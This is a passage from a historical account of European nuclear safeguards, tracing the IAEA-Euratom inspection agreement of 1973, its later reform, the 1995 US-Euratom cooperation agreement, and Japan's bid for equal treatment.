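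Article III no longer contained the word "equivalent". Every party without nuclear weapons had to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, so Euratom inspection could not satisfy the treaty by itself. Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons could conclude theirs together, and Fisher told the Geneva conference that this provision allowed an agreement between the IAEA and another international organisation. He added that the Agency should use existing records and safeguards, provided that it could "satisfy itself" that nobody had diverted material to weapons. Roshchin described the same article simply as international control by the IAEA. Neither man specified how often the Agency's inspectors could enter a German fuel factory or whether they could weigh the uranium themselves.

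The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and all the Euratom members except France signed it. According to the official record, Luxembourg signed on 14 August, Belgium and the Netherlands on 20 August, Italy on 28 January 1969 and West Germany on 28 November 1969. Bunn instead writes that all five signed on the
opening day. They then delayed ratification while they negotiated over what the IAEA's inspectors would be allowed to do.

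## The 1973 agreement that added IAEA inspection to Euratom's

The NPT came into force on 5 March 1970 without the five Euratom members that had signed it. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. They had announced on signing that they wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's work and the Community to keep its existing rights and obligations. The treaty therefore did not yet bind West Germany, the country the Soviet Union most wanted it to cover.

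### What the delay won

The IAEA first needed new rules, because its existing system covered individual reactors and fuel supplies, whereas the treaty called for inspection of a country's whole civil nuclear industry. In May 1970 the Agency's Board set up a committee to draft a model agreement for every country without nuclear weapons. *The Negotiation of the IAEA-EURATOM NPT Safeguards Arrangements in Western Europe* (Howlett, 1990) describes the committee as a mixture of diplomats, lawyers, chemists and physicists with a very broad range of political opinions. In 1971 the Board approved the model, which is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

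David Fischer, who ran the IAEA's external relations at the time (and is not the American negotiator Adrian Fisher), later wrote that the treaty would have had little value without West Germany, Japan and a few other industrial holdouts, so the model had to meet their concerns about industrial espionage and unequal treatment (Fischer 2007). It therefore kept human inspection to a minimum. It covered only material in plants that a government had declared, and in normal operation it let inspectors into only a few "strategic points" agreed beforehand.

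Fischer thought that limiting inspection to declared plants and strategic points "proved crucial". In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run an extensive weapons programme that IAEA safeguards had not detected. Sterling Cole had feared in 1958 that other regions would demand whatever Euratom got. The concessions that helped bring in West Germany and Japan applied to every country that used the model, so other countries got them without having to ask.

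The five then used the same leverage over their own agreement. Fischer's 1973 explanation, *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, dates the start of the talks to November 1971. The two sides agreed on a text by July 1972, after seven rounds, and signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had made their own agreements with the IAEA before joining the Community, also signed. At the ceremony Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, predicted that the agreement would influence other industrial countries. It was due to cover more than half of the nuclear power plants in countries without nuclear weapons.

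Delaying ratification also put the five states' supply of American fuel at risk, as Belgium had feared in 1967. Fischer read the treaty to mean that the United States could no longer legally supply their reactors until they ratified it. This pressure cannot have been overwhelming, because they did not ratify until May 1975, two years after signing the agreement. The agreement came into force in 1977, almost nine years after the treaty opened for signature.

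### How the agreement divides the work

Under Article 3, Euratom applies its own safeguards in the member countries without nuclear weapons, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The article, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973), requires this verification to include "independent measurements and observations". IAEA inspectors could therefore enter the plants and weigh the uranium, which the 1967 comparison of Euratom to a bookkeeper and the IAEA to an auditor had left unclear. The agreement is also known as INFCIRC/193, and an attached protocol sets out the division of labour in more detail.

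Plant operators report to Euratom, which checks their figures, keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes in each plant's stock. Euratom also collects the design information, which the two organisations examine together. If the Community regards a design as particularly sensitive, IAEA staff have to read it on the Community's premises.

Euratom must send a special report without delay if it believes that a plant may have lost more than an agreed quantity of material, or if a seal or barrier has changed so that someone could have removed material. The 1958 agreement did not expressly require Euratom to send such reports to Washington.

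Each plant has a confidential document, called a facility attachment, that contains the detailed inspection plan. Euratom proposes the inspection methods and the number of inspector-days, and Euratom and the IAEA write the document together. They base the number of days partly on how effective Euratom's safeguards are and how independent its inspectors are of the plants' operators. In normal conditions the IAEA may not exceed the agreed number, but this limit holds only while Euratom keeps sending its reports and carrying out its share of the inspections.

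Euratom draws up the general inspection schedule in cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections. The protocol requires them to work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve the IAEA's purposes. They make their own checks only if the two organisations have foreseen the need and written the check into the detailed arrangements, or if an IAEA inspector finds during a visit that a check is essential and urgent, that he could not do his job without it, and that nobody could have foreseen the need.

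The agreement also lets the Community reject any inspector the IAEA proposes, which addressed the old fear of Soviet inspectors in West German factories. If repeated refusals impede inspection, the IAEA's director general can refer the matter to its Board.

The 1973 agreement prohibits less than the 1958 agreement with the United States. Its purpose is to keep nuclear material out of weapons and other explosives, so a government can withdraw material from inspection for another military use, such as a submarine reactor, after making arrangements with the IAEA and Euratom. American uranium remained subject to the 1958 promise, which ruled out any military use.

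### A fuel factory through one year

Consider a factory that turns 400 tonnes of uranium, enriched to 3 per cent, into reactor fuel each year. The agreement limits how much routine inspection the IAEA may carry out there. The formula counts material in "effective kilograms", which for uranium of this kind means its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment:

400,000 × 0.03² = 360 effective kilograms

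For a factory handling uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent, the ceiling is a third of a man-year plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram. A man-year is 300 days of one inspector's access to a plant, so the ceiling is:

100 + (0.4 × 360) = 244 inspector-days

A power reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. The limit for a factory that handles a tonne of plutonium a year is about 950, because the rules concentrate inspection on material that somebody could quickly make into a bomb. The facility attachment would normally set a figure below these limits.

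Each month the factory sends its records of receipts and shipments to Euratom in Luxembourg, which checks them and forwards the changes to the IAEA in Vienna. Before an inspection, Euratom also sends the IAEA a list of the items it plans to check, with their types and contents, so that the IAEA can decide whether to attend. The IAEA has to give a week's notice of a routine inspection at this factory, or 24 hours' notice if the factory handled plutonium, but it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced.

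Suppose the factory has 500 containers in storage. Euratom's inspector picks 100 at random, weighs them and takes samples. The IAEA's inspector watches, checks that the scales are calibrated and gets duplicates of some of the samples for the IAEA's own analysis. Afterwards Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers. If the IAEA did not attend, it receives an inspection report instead.

In his 1973 article Fischer called this a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Even a thin layer can be effective. If 25 of the 500 containers hold less uranium than their labels claim, and the IAEA takes duplicates from 30 of the containers that Euratom has picked, it has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of the 25. It would then detect the fraud if its analysis could identify a mislabelled container.

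That calculation assumes Euratom picks its 100 containers at random. If its inspector knows about the fraud and avoids the false containers, the IAEA's chance of finding one falls to zero, however carefully it analyses the samples. Fischer made random selection a condition of the method. The protocol requires the two organisations to agree on the selection technique in advance, and an IAEA inspector who attends can make sure the Euratom inspector follows it.

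Once a year the factory counts everything it holds, and the inspectors check its material balance. If the stock is 100 kilograms short of the records, the IAEA states that 100 kilograms are unaccounted for and gives the limits of accuracy. In this statement, which the agreement calls the "technical conclusion" of the IAEA's work, the agency does not judge whether anyone stole uranium.

The IAEA then tells the Community its results and conclusions. If it finds Euratom's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, and the two sides must consult immediately. The IAEA needs the Community's agreement to enter places outside the usual strategic points, but its Board can demand urgent action before any dispute over access is settled. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can report this to the United Nations Security Council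 and General Assembly. The Community can take most disputes to arbitration, but it cannot challenge that finding there.

### Two inspectors for one job

In practice, the two organisations used one of two working methods, depending on the type of plant. Under the "observation regime", IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors at work. In "joint teams", the two groups carried out the checks together.

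Neither method saved much labour. An observer has to stay in the plant for as long as the person he is observing, and the IAEA was spending 450 inspector-days a year on observation at one German fuel factory, according to *Safeguards in the European Union*, which the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo published in 1995. The plant in the example above would have to handle almost 1,000 tonnes a year before the agreement's formula allowed that many inspector-days. Thorstensen and Chitumbo regarded the German factory and two plants that made mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, as extreme cases of excessive inspection. Fuel factories accounted for 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the agreement.

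The laboratories had the same problem. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples during its inspections in the Community. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assumed that Euratom took at least as many and thought half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video systems to watch the same kinds of plants.

The IAEA and Euratom set up a working group in September 1991. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the group's proposals as the New Partnership Approach. The main principle was "one job, one person". Where two inspectors had done or watched the same task, one would now do it, and quality checks would allow both organisations to rely on the result. They would also share equipment, laboratories, research and training, and replace inspectors with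 instruments where possible.

At a light-water reactor without mixed-oxide fuel, the new scheme called for one full inventory check a year, three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, and further visits when spent fuel left the site. One inspector from either organisation could make the quarterly visits. The scheme covered forty such reactors, so the two organisations could in principle avoid sending a second inspector on 120 visits a year. The factory in the example would have one annual inventory check and no more than five shorter inspections.

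Negotiations over the new terms were still under way in November 1993, when a British minister, quoted in Hansard (1993), reported considerable progress. By 1995, however, the IAEA could report large savings in inspector-days at the three most heavily inspected factories.

| Factory | Earlier method | IAEA days a year before | IAEA days a year after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First mixed-oxide plant | Joint team | 650 | 330 |
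| Second mixed-oxide plant | Joint team | About 410 | 290 |
| German low-enriched uranium plant | Observation | 450 | 65 |

Across all the countries under the agreement, IAEA inspection fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. The new approach was only part of the reason, since two large plants had shut down and the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. The three factories in the table account for about 825 of the 1,800 days cut. Fischer later put the reduction at nearly 25 per cent, but he was counting inspections rather than inspector-days. One inspection could take several people several days, so both figures can be right.

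Relying more on Euratom saved the IAEA time, some of which it used for inspections in the countries that had emerged from the Soviet Union. The Agency had a limited number of inspectors, and they were more useful in a country that had never had international inspection than in a German factory that Euratom already inspected.

### France

In 1967, West Germany and Italy feared that France would escape inspection if the IAEA displaced Euratom, but Euratom continued to inspect civil material in France. The Euratom Treaty does not distinguish between members with and without nuclear weapons, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes a single system that the Commission operates for all member states.

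France did not sign the 1973 agreement and stayed out of the NPT until the early 1990s. It has a separate agreement involving the IAEA, INFCIRC/290. Sudakovova explains that such agreements with nuclear-armed countries cover only the facilities those countries allow the IAEA to inspect. Euratom can therefore inspect a civil plant in France that the IAEA never visits.

This matters to the other members because nuclear material crosses the French border. If a German utility sends spent fuel to a French reprocessing plant, Euratom has to notify the IAEA of any sizeable shipment. But the 1973 agreement exempts transfers within the Community from the ad hoc inspections that the IAEA can otherwise make before material leaves. If the fuel will not be under IAEA safeguards in France, the IAEA must receive confirmation within three months that France has accepted it. From then on, outsiders depend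 on Euratom to track the plutonium until it returns to a country under the agreement.

France can make its own plutonium for weapons, so a suspicious outsider would be more concerned about a dispute over how much plutonium belonged to Germany and should be returned. Euratom is well placed to settle this because it can inspect on both sides of the border, while the IAEA may have first-hand evidence from only one side.

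### Inspection since the 1990s

The Iraqi programme showed that inspectors could count every declared container correctly and still miss a secret plant. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives it wider information and access so that it can look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. Euratom concluded one in 1998, and according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies it came into force on 30 April 2004.

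Euratom is also less able to help find secret plants. Its great strength is its accounts of declared material, and a workshop making parts for an enrichment plant might hold no uranium. The IAEA needs information from governments as well, and it has to judge for itself whether a country's declarations are complete.

When the IAEA is satisfied that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce routine inspection of declared plants under integrated safeguards. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced arrangements for doing this in every EU country that had significant nuclear activities but no nuclear weapons. Euratom and the IAEA have also continued to replace visits with equipment. In 2014 a Commission official presented a security plan for a joint network through which they would monitor plants remotely.

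Every EU member without nuclear weapons has joined the 1973 agreement, so France is now the only member outside it. Britain has left Euratom, so the inspectorate no longer covers some of what were its most demanding sites, including Sellafield.

On 6 July 2025, a new regulation, approved by the Council, replaced Euratom's 2005 accounting rules. The European Commission (2025) had found in a 2022 evaluation that the old rules had worked but were becoming less effective as technology changed. The new rules require more electronic reporting and reduce the burden on users with small amounts of material. Operators of certain complex installations must consider safeguards at the design stage, before walls and pipes make measurement difficult. The regulation also has reporting templates for new types of reactors and for deep underground stores of spent fuel, where inspectors cannot easily recount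 the fuel once it is sealed in.

The IAEA reports its findings to its Board each year. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the Agency had drawn its "broader conclusion" for 75 countries for 2025, meaning it found that all nuclear material in those countries, declared or undeclared, had remained in peaceful activities. The statement expressed concern about Iran and regretted that war had prevented the same conclusion for Ukraine. It raised no concern about an EU member, though the EU would be unlikely to do so in its own statement, and it did not break down the total by region.

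### How far the IAEA relies on Euratom

Blix anticipated the main objection to the New Partnership Approach when he addressed the Board in June 1992. He assumed that the IAEA's members would accept a partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". Thorstensen and Chitumbo replied that the Agency still performed every activity its own criteria required and drew its own conclusions. Piotr Szymanski, a former Euratom safeguards director whom Sudakovova quotes, also thought that both organisations had reduced their work without giving up independent conclusions. All of them had helped to run the system they were defending, which is a reason to examine what an IAEA inspector could discover if Euratom's inspectors were dishonest.

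At the annual inventory, the IAEA inspector could discover a good deal, because he is in the building, can check the scales and can have samples analysed separately. He does not have to trust the Euratom inspector beside him as long as he makes sure that the containers are chosen at random.

The quarterly reactor visits are harder to defend if only a Euratom inspector attends. The IAEA then relies largely on seals and cameras, and under the new approach a Euratom inspector could install and collect the camera units. Thorstensen and Chitumbo described devices that would confirm where each unit had been, and IAEA staff reviewed the recordings together with Euratom's in Luxembourg. But in 1995 engineers were still developing a way to detect tampering with one of the surveillance systems. The IAEA has to trust the Euratom inspector unless the equipment is tamper-proof, in which case he does little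 more than carry the IAEA's evidence.

The IAEA also depends on the inspected side for information in its other agreements. Fischer's 1973 explanation describes Euratom's reporting system as very much the same as in those agreements, under which a national authority supplies the accounts. Euratom's accounts are probably more trustworthy than most, because its staff come from several countries and do not answer to the government whose plants they inspect. The arrangement is unusual because Euratom's staff carry out some of the inspection as well as the accounting.

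The IAEA's own presence was also modest, at 1,200 inspector-days a year in the mid-1990s, equivalent to four people spending every working day inside a plant. Euratom had about 130 inspectors in 2016, though the comparison is rough because they also covered France and Britain and spent much of their time outside the plants. Even so, the IAEA would have needed many more people to replace Euratom. If it had come to distrust Euratom, it could have asked for special inspections or told the Board that it could no longer verify the material, but it could not quickly have taken over Euratom's inspections.

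Other governments have limited means of judging whether the IAEA is being too trusting. Under the agreement, the IAEA may not publish what it learns in the plants, and it needs the consent of the Community or the countries concerned to publish even summary figures. But it may give its Board specific information when its responsibilities require it. The Soviet Union had a seat on the Board, so it could question IAEA officials about their work in West German factories, a right it did not have when Euratom alone inspected them.

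## The American attempt to regain control of its material, 1978 to 1996

The 1973 agreement settled who would inspect European plants, but it gave no outside government a say in whether those plants should separate plutonium, and by the late 1970s Washington was more worried about separation than inspection. India had exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which became law on 10 March 1978. Its sponsors wanted the United States to have consent rights over its nuclear exports everywhere, meaning the right to approve what a customer later did with the material, such as reprocessing it or sending it to another country.

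### What the Act asked of Euratom

*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine guarantees that the law requires in a new agreement with a country without nuclear weapons. Euratom already met some of them. It had promised in 1958 that American material would serve no military purpose and would not leave the Community without American approval, and the IAEA had been carrying out inspections in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states since 1977. Other guarantees were new. The United States would have the right to take back its material if the customer exploded a nuclear device or broke off IAEA safeguards. The customer would also need American approval to store plutonium and highly enriched uranium and, above all, to reprocess American fuel.

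The Act also applied to agreements already in force. It directed the president to renegotiate them and made prior approval of reprocessing a condition of every export licence. A European utility could therefore lose its supply of American fuel for lack of a guarantee that the 1958 agreement had not required.

Reprocessing mattered so much because it shortens the time a government needs to make a weapon once it decides to cheat. While the plutonium is still in spent fuel, inspectors have a chance to raise the alarm, but a government that seizes a store of separated plutonium might have a weapon within weeks. For reprocessing plants not yet operating in March 1978, the Act required American officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether they would get timely warning of a diversion. Its sponsors evidently thought that inspection alone, whether by Euratom or the IAEA, was not enough protection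 once plutonium had been separated.

According to Kerr and Nikitin, the Energy Department must publish a finding that an approval will not harm American security, report its reasons to Congress and normally wait until Congress has been in session for fifteen days. The first case came in August 1978, when Japan asked to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Under the same rules, a West German utility would have needed Washington's permission to have American fuel reprocessed in France. The 1958 agreement let it do so without that permission.

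### Why Euratom could refuse

Euratom replied that an American statute could not legally change an international agreement. The agreement's supply terms had another seventeen years to run and gave the United States no right to approve reprocessing.

The Europeans also had strong practical reasons. France and Britain were building up large reprocessing businesses, West Germany was among their customers, and all three planned to use the plutonium as reactor fuel. Case-by-case approval would have given American officials a veto over those plans. It would also have created a barrier within the Community, where nuclear material was supposed to move as freely as other goods. Euratom had both points written into the agreement it eventually signed. The *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* forbids either side to use its provisions to interfere with the other's nuclear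 policy or to impede the movement of material within the Community.

The United States had lost much of its leverage over Euratom. In 1958 Euratom could hardly have bought enriched uranium anywhere else. By 1978 the Soviet Union had been enriching uranium for West European utilities for several years, and Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, was running its own plants. Eurodif, a French-led company, opened a much larger one in 1979. The AEC had encouraged these efforts in 1974 when it stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. An American embargo would still have hurt utilities with long-term contracts, but it would no longer have shut down the European industry.

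An embargo would not have given Washington control over the fuel it had already delivered. That fuel would have stayed in Europe under the old terms, and its owners could have kept reprocessing it. The United States had been best placed to obtain a right of consent over reprocessing in 1958, when Euratom badly needed a reactor programme.

Washington had one other means of pressure on Euratom. Much of the spent fuel that Japan sent to Britain and France had come from the United States, so the European reprocessing companies needed American approval to serve an important customer. Washington might have withheld that approval until Euratom gave way, but this would also have caused a quarrel with Japan. It granted the 1978 request, and ten years later it gave Japan advance approval for thirty years.

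### The yearly waivers

Congress had foreseen some difficulty with Euratom. For agreements with groups of countries, the Act suspended the new condition on reprocessing for thirty days, and for another twenty-three months if the group agreed to negotiate. Euratom let the first deadline pass in April 1978, and American fuel exports to the Community stopped. They resumed that summer after Euratom agreed to talks, though it did not commit to any changes.

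After the two years, the president could extend the exemption for twelve months at a time if he determined that ending cooperation would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise endanger the common defence. Carter signed the first extension in February 1980. Reagan, Bush and Clinton also signed extensions, and Clinton signed the sixteenth and last in March 1995.

Each president in effect certified that enforcing a non-proliferation law against Euratom would harm non-proliferation. This judgement was defensible, because an embargo would have sent European utilities to other suppliers, including the Soviet Union, and made it harder to get European help in restraining exports to countries such as Pakistan. But the waivers also removed any reason for Euratom to compromise, since it could expect to keep both its American fuel and its freedom to reprocess. Talks during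 the 1980s produced no new agreement.

Both sides had to negotiate because the additional agreement of 1960, as amended and extended, was to expire on 31 December 1995. American law allows no export of reactors or reactor fuel without an agreement. A president could waive a licensing condition, but he could not replace a missing agreement. Any new agreement would have to contain the nine guarantees unless the president asked Congress to accept an exemption.

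Negotiations began in 1992 and ended in May 1995, according to Nuclear Monitor's *US* (1995), which calls them lengthy and difficult. Clinton authorised the agreement on 1 November, and the two sides signed it in Brussels six days later. Because Congress had ninety days of session to review it, it took effect only on 12 April 1996. The old supply terms had lapsed more than three months earlier, and nothing had replaced them in the meantime.

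### What each side obtained

| | 1958 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Euratom, with American officials assessing its system | Euratom and the IAEA |
| Role of the IAEA | Consultation about a possible transfer | Its agreements with Euratom form part of the required safeguards |
| Reprocessing | No American approval needed | American approval given in advance for listed plants |
| American remedies | Ending cooperation | Suspending the approval, ending cooperation or demanding material back, on stated grounds |

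#### Safeguards and the IAEA

The new agreement relied on Euratom's inspections and on IAEA inspections under three agreements, one for the members without nuclear weapons, one for Britain and one for France. American officials still had no right to enter a European plant.

"Equivalent" safeguards, which negotiators had kept out of the NPT in 1968, returned in a fallback provision. If one of the IAEA agreements ceased to apply, Euratom would first have to seek an equally effective replacement with the Agency. If that proved impossible, Euratom could assure the United States that its own inspections provided equivalent coverage. If it could not apply such safeguards either, the two sides would have to make another arrangement. Washington therefore accepted that Euratom might again inspect alone, but only as a second choice.

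The agreement is also reciprocal, unlike the 1958 agreement, and gives the Community the equal status that Dulles thought it needed. Material that Europe sends to the United States must stay out of military use there and come under the American agreement with the IAEA.

#### Approval in advance

The United States obtained its consent right and immediately gave its consent for the life of the agreement. Euratom may reprocess American fuel at any plant listed in an annex. The original list has Sellafield, with a yearly capacity of 2,700 tonnes of uranium and other heavy metal, La Hague in Normandy, with 1,600 tonnes, Marcoule in southern France, with 400 tonnes, and a small plant at Dounreay. A second list covers factories that turn plutonium into fuel, including sites in Belgium and Germany. The United States listed no reprocessing plants of its own.

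All the European reprocessing plants on the list were in France or Britain, where the IAEA could visit only the facilities that the government opened to it. Euratom was therefore the only inspectorate with a general right to enter the plants that separated plutonium from American fuel, so the United States still relied heavily on the self-inspection it had accepted in 1958.

Euratom can add a plant to the list by notifying the United States of its name, type, location and capacity. Euratom must also confirm that its accounting rules apply in full, that the plant has adequate physical protection and, if the IAEA will inspect the plant, that the two organisations have agreed how inspections will work. The United States has thirty days to reply, and its reply may state only that it has received the notice. American officials can discuss a planned addition in the regular consultations but cannot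 block it.

Other activities did not require a list. Euratom could enrich American uranium up to 20 per cent, the old ceiling for fuel exports, but needed written terms to go further. If a European reactor burned a mixture of American and other fuel, the approvals applied only to a share of the plutonium equal to the American share of the fuel. If a quarter of the fuel came from the United States, one kilogram of plutonium in every four was under American control.

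#### Suspension

The United States can suspend its approval only on objective evidence of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. The *Agreed Minute*, which forms part of the agreement, gives examples of how grave the situation must be:

- a member without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device;
- a member state materially violates the NPT or its safeguards agreement;
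- the IAEA's Board takes measures against a member state;
- war or serious disorder directly threatens the safeguards or the protection of the plants.

Only the president can decide on a suspension, and the United States must first consult the European Commission at cabinet level. Dislike of a country's choice of fuel cycle is not a valid ground for suspension, and the president must lift the suspension as soon as the situation allows.

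A suspension also has to cover all of the Community's reprocessing and plutonium work. If plutonium disappeared from one French plant and the French government obstructed the investigation, the president could not withdraw approval for that plant alone. He would have to withdraw it for the British plants and the Belgian and German fuel factories too. Similarly, in 1958 the United States could punish one country only by ending cooperation with all six.

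Even during a suspension, Euratom can exempt much of its American material. It may treat an amount equal to its stock from the earlier agreements as subject only to those agreements, which did not restrict reprocessing. If three-quarters of the American material in Europe had arrived under the earlier agreements, the suspension would affect only the remaining quarter. Euratom thus conceded a consent right over its old stock in normal times but kept the right to return to the original terms in a serious dispute.

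The United States did gain a remedy it lacked in 1958. It can demand the return of material if a member without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device, or if a member ends its IAEA safeguards agreement without replacing it. It must first consult, allow time to correct the problem and pay the market value of whatever it takes back.

### The objections in Washington

The agreement's sharpest critics had helped to write the 1978 Act. John Glenn had been one of its main sponsors in the Senate. Paul Leventhal, who had made the Plumbat affair public in 1977, had worked on the Act as a Senate committee staff member and now ran the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that opposed the civil use of plutonium. They objected that the agreement gave up the control the Act was meant to secure, because the United States was approving decades of reprocessing all at once and could hardly ever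 withdraw its approval.

The Clinton administration replied that the agreement met every requirement of the law. Kerr and Nikitin explain that an ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it, whereas one that the president has exempted from any of the nine guarantees takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. Clinton submitted this one as an ordinary agreement, so the critics needed a majority to stop it, which they did not get.

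The administration had a good case on the wording of the Act. The law requires a customer to obtain approval before reprocessing, but it does not limit each approval to a single shipment. Congress had also let the thirty-year approval for Japan stand in 1988. The critics had a stronger case on the Act's purpose. American officials were supposed to ask whether they would have timely warning of a diversion from a new plant, but asking was useless if they had no power to keep the plant off the list.

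Both sides also had to consider that, without an agreement, European companies would go on reprocessing and the United States would gain no new rights over the fuel they already held. By 1995 all the Community's members had joined the NPT, so the danger that one of them would seize plutonium for a first bomb was smaller than it had looked in 1958. The agreement modestly improved on the old terms but fell well short of what Congress had demanded in 1978.

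The growth of the Community weakened American control in another way. Sweden in 1983 and Finland in 1985 had concluded their own agreements with the United States, when the Act's requirements already applied. Both countries joined the Community in 1995, and Euratom's agreement then replaced theirs. American officials had raised this problem in 1962 with Norway in mind. Under what was now a general rule, any new member received Euratom's terms.

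### The agreement in 2026

The agreement's first term ran for thirty years from the date it took effect. Nuclear Monitor gave 2025 as the expected end date, but the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* gives 12 April 2026, followed by extensions of five years each. Either side could have stopped the first of these automatic extensions by giving written notice by October 2025.

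Neither side appears to have ended the agreement. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin still listed it as renewing automatically and mentioned no termination, so it has almost certainly entered a second term, which runs until April 2031. Britain left Euratom and has had its own agreement with the United States since the end of 2020. Marcoule's reprocessing plant closed in 1997, so La Hague is the only large reprocessing plant the agreement still covers.

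The two sides' dependence on each other has also changed. According to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, Canada and Kazakhstan were the European Union's largest sources of natural uranium in 2025, and Russia supplied about 16 per cent. That year American utilities sent 5.5 million pounds of uranium to France for enrichment, about a sixth of all they sent to enrichers. If Washington ended the agreement to obtain stricter terms, it would put pressure on a supplier of American power stations.

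American material already in Europe would remain subject to the peaceful-use guarantee, the safeguards and the rules on physical protection after the agreement ended. After notice of termination, the two sides would have to agree on what became of the other rights, including the approval for reprocessing. If they could not, the question would go to arbitration, and the whole agreement would stay in force until the arbitrators ruled.

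## Japan, Argentina and Brazil, and Britain: who else obtained similar terms

Sweden and Finland received Euratom's terms by joining the Community. Countries outside the Community had to negotiate for them. Sterling Cole had warned in 1958 that whole regions would do the same. Japan was the first to ask, although it belonged to no regional body.

### Japan asks for equality with Euratom

Japan had accepted American inspection on ordinary terms in 1958 and IAEA inspection from 1963. By the mid-1970s the Agency's inspectors covered almost all of its nuclear material, so Japan, unlike West Germany, was not trying to keep them out. It wanted to be sure that inspection would not burden its companies more than it burdened their European competitors.

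*Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*, by the historian Yu Takeda, describes three days of talks between Japanese and West German officials in Tokyo in March 1968. The Japanese said that Euratom's safeguards were less strict than the IAEA's, and the Germans denied it. Japanese companies had already complained that IAEA inspection did not necessarily protect their industrial secrets. If Euratom was more lenient, a German fuel factory would have a commercial advantage over a Japanese one.

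Japan at first also wanted equality with the nuclear powers. According to diplomatic papers described in The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012), it argued for this in 1969, met strong American resistance and asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom. When it signed the NPT in February 1970, it announced that it would consider, before ratifying, whether its agreement with the IAEA left it worse off than other countries, especially those in Euratom.

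The treaty allowed eighteen months to complete an IAEA agreement once formal talks had begun. Japan avoided triggering this limit by calling its talks "preliminary", and the IAEA accepted this. In November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed its own agreement, Japan and the IAEA settled the main point. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 1975) explains that the IAEA would use the same inspection methods and the same amount of inspection in Japan as in Euratom, provided that Japan brought its national system up to the same technical standard.

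Some IAEA staff disliked the concession. In February 1974 the American representative in Vienna, Dwight Porter, told a Japanese adviser that the Agency was going out of its way to hold down "the logical opposition argument" from its safeguards department. Porter wanted Japan to ratify, so he had reason to stress how much Japan had been given. Still, his remark supports Cole's view that an exception for Europe would be hard to refuse to others, even when the safeguards department had good arguments against it.

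Japan's ratification faced obstacles besides inspection. The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) reports that the government also wanted to avoid upsetting members of the ruling party who favoured Japanese nuclear weapons. The Foreign Ministry noted in 1975 that equal treatment alone would not settle the matter. Japan depended on the United States for most of its enriched uranium, and the ministry thought that staying outside the treaty put this supply at risk. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

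### What Japan's inspectorate received

Japan signed its agreement with the IAEA on 4 March 1977. The attached protocol, reproduced in *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* from JAEA, Japan's state nuclear research body, gives Japanese inspectors much the same role as Euratom's have under the 1973 agreement. The government keeps the nuclear material accounts and proposes how much inspection each plant needs, and IAEA inspectors observe Japanese inspections whenever that is enough.

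Cole had not foreseen a demand like Article 2 of the protocol. It entitles Japan to treatment no less favourable than the IAEA gives any other state or "group of States", as long as the Japanese system is equally effective and has the same "functional independence". Japan could therefore claim future concessions to Euratom as well as existing ones. When the IAEA cut its inspections in the Community after 1992, for example, Japan had a legal basis to ask for similar cuts.

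Japan did not obtain self-inspection of the kind Euratom had in 1958. The main agreement, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978), requires the Agency to verify the findings of Japan's national system and to include its own measurements in doing so.

### One government inspecting itself

Japan's inspectors, unlike Euratom's, all come from the country they inspect. The protocol requires functional independence without defining it, and a national inspectorate can be independent of the companies it inspects and still take orders from the government.

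In 1985 Haginoya, who ran the Nuclear Material Control Centre, described Japan's arrangements in *The national system of safeguards*. The Centre handled the material accounts and analysed samples for the government. The Science and Technology Agency had 17 inspectors who could visit any nuclear plant. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for promoting Japanese industry, provided another 87, who were safety inspectors and could inspect only commercial power stations.

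Haginoya wrote that Japan's system was meant chiefly to verify that no diversion had occurred, and was not designed to prevent theft. This is the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which a government guards against theft and outsiders check the government. Japan's inspectors applied roughly the IAEA's criteria, so their measurements could save the Agency work. But a Japanese government that had decided to divert plutonium could have told its inspectors what to report.

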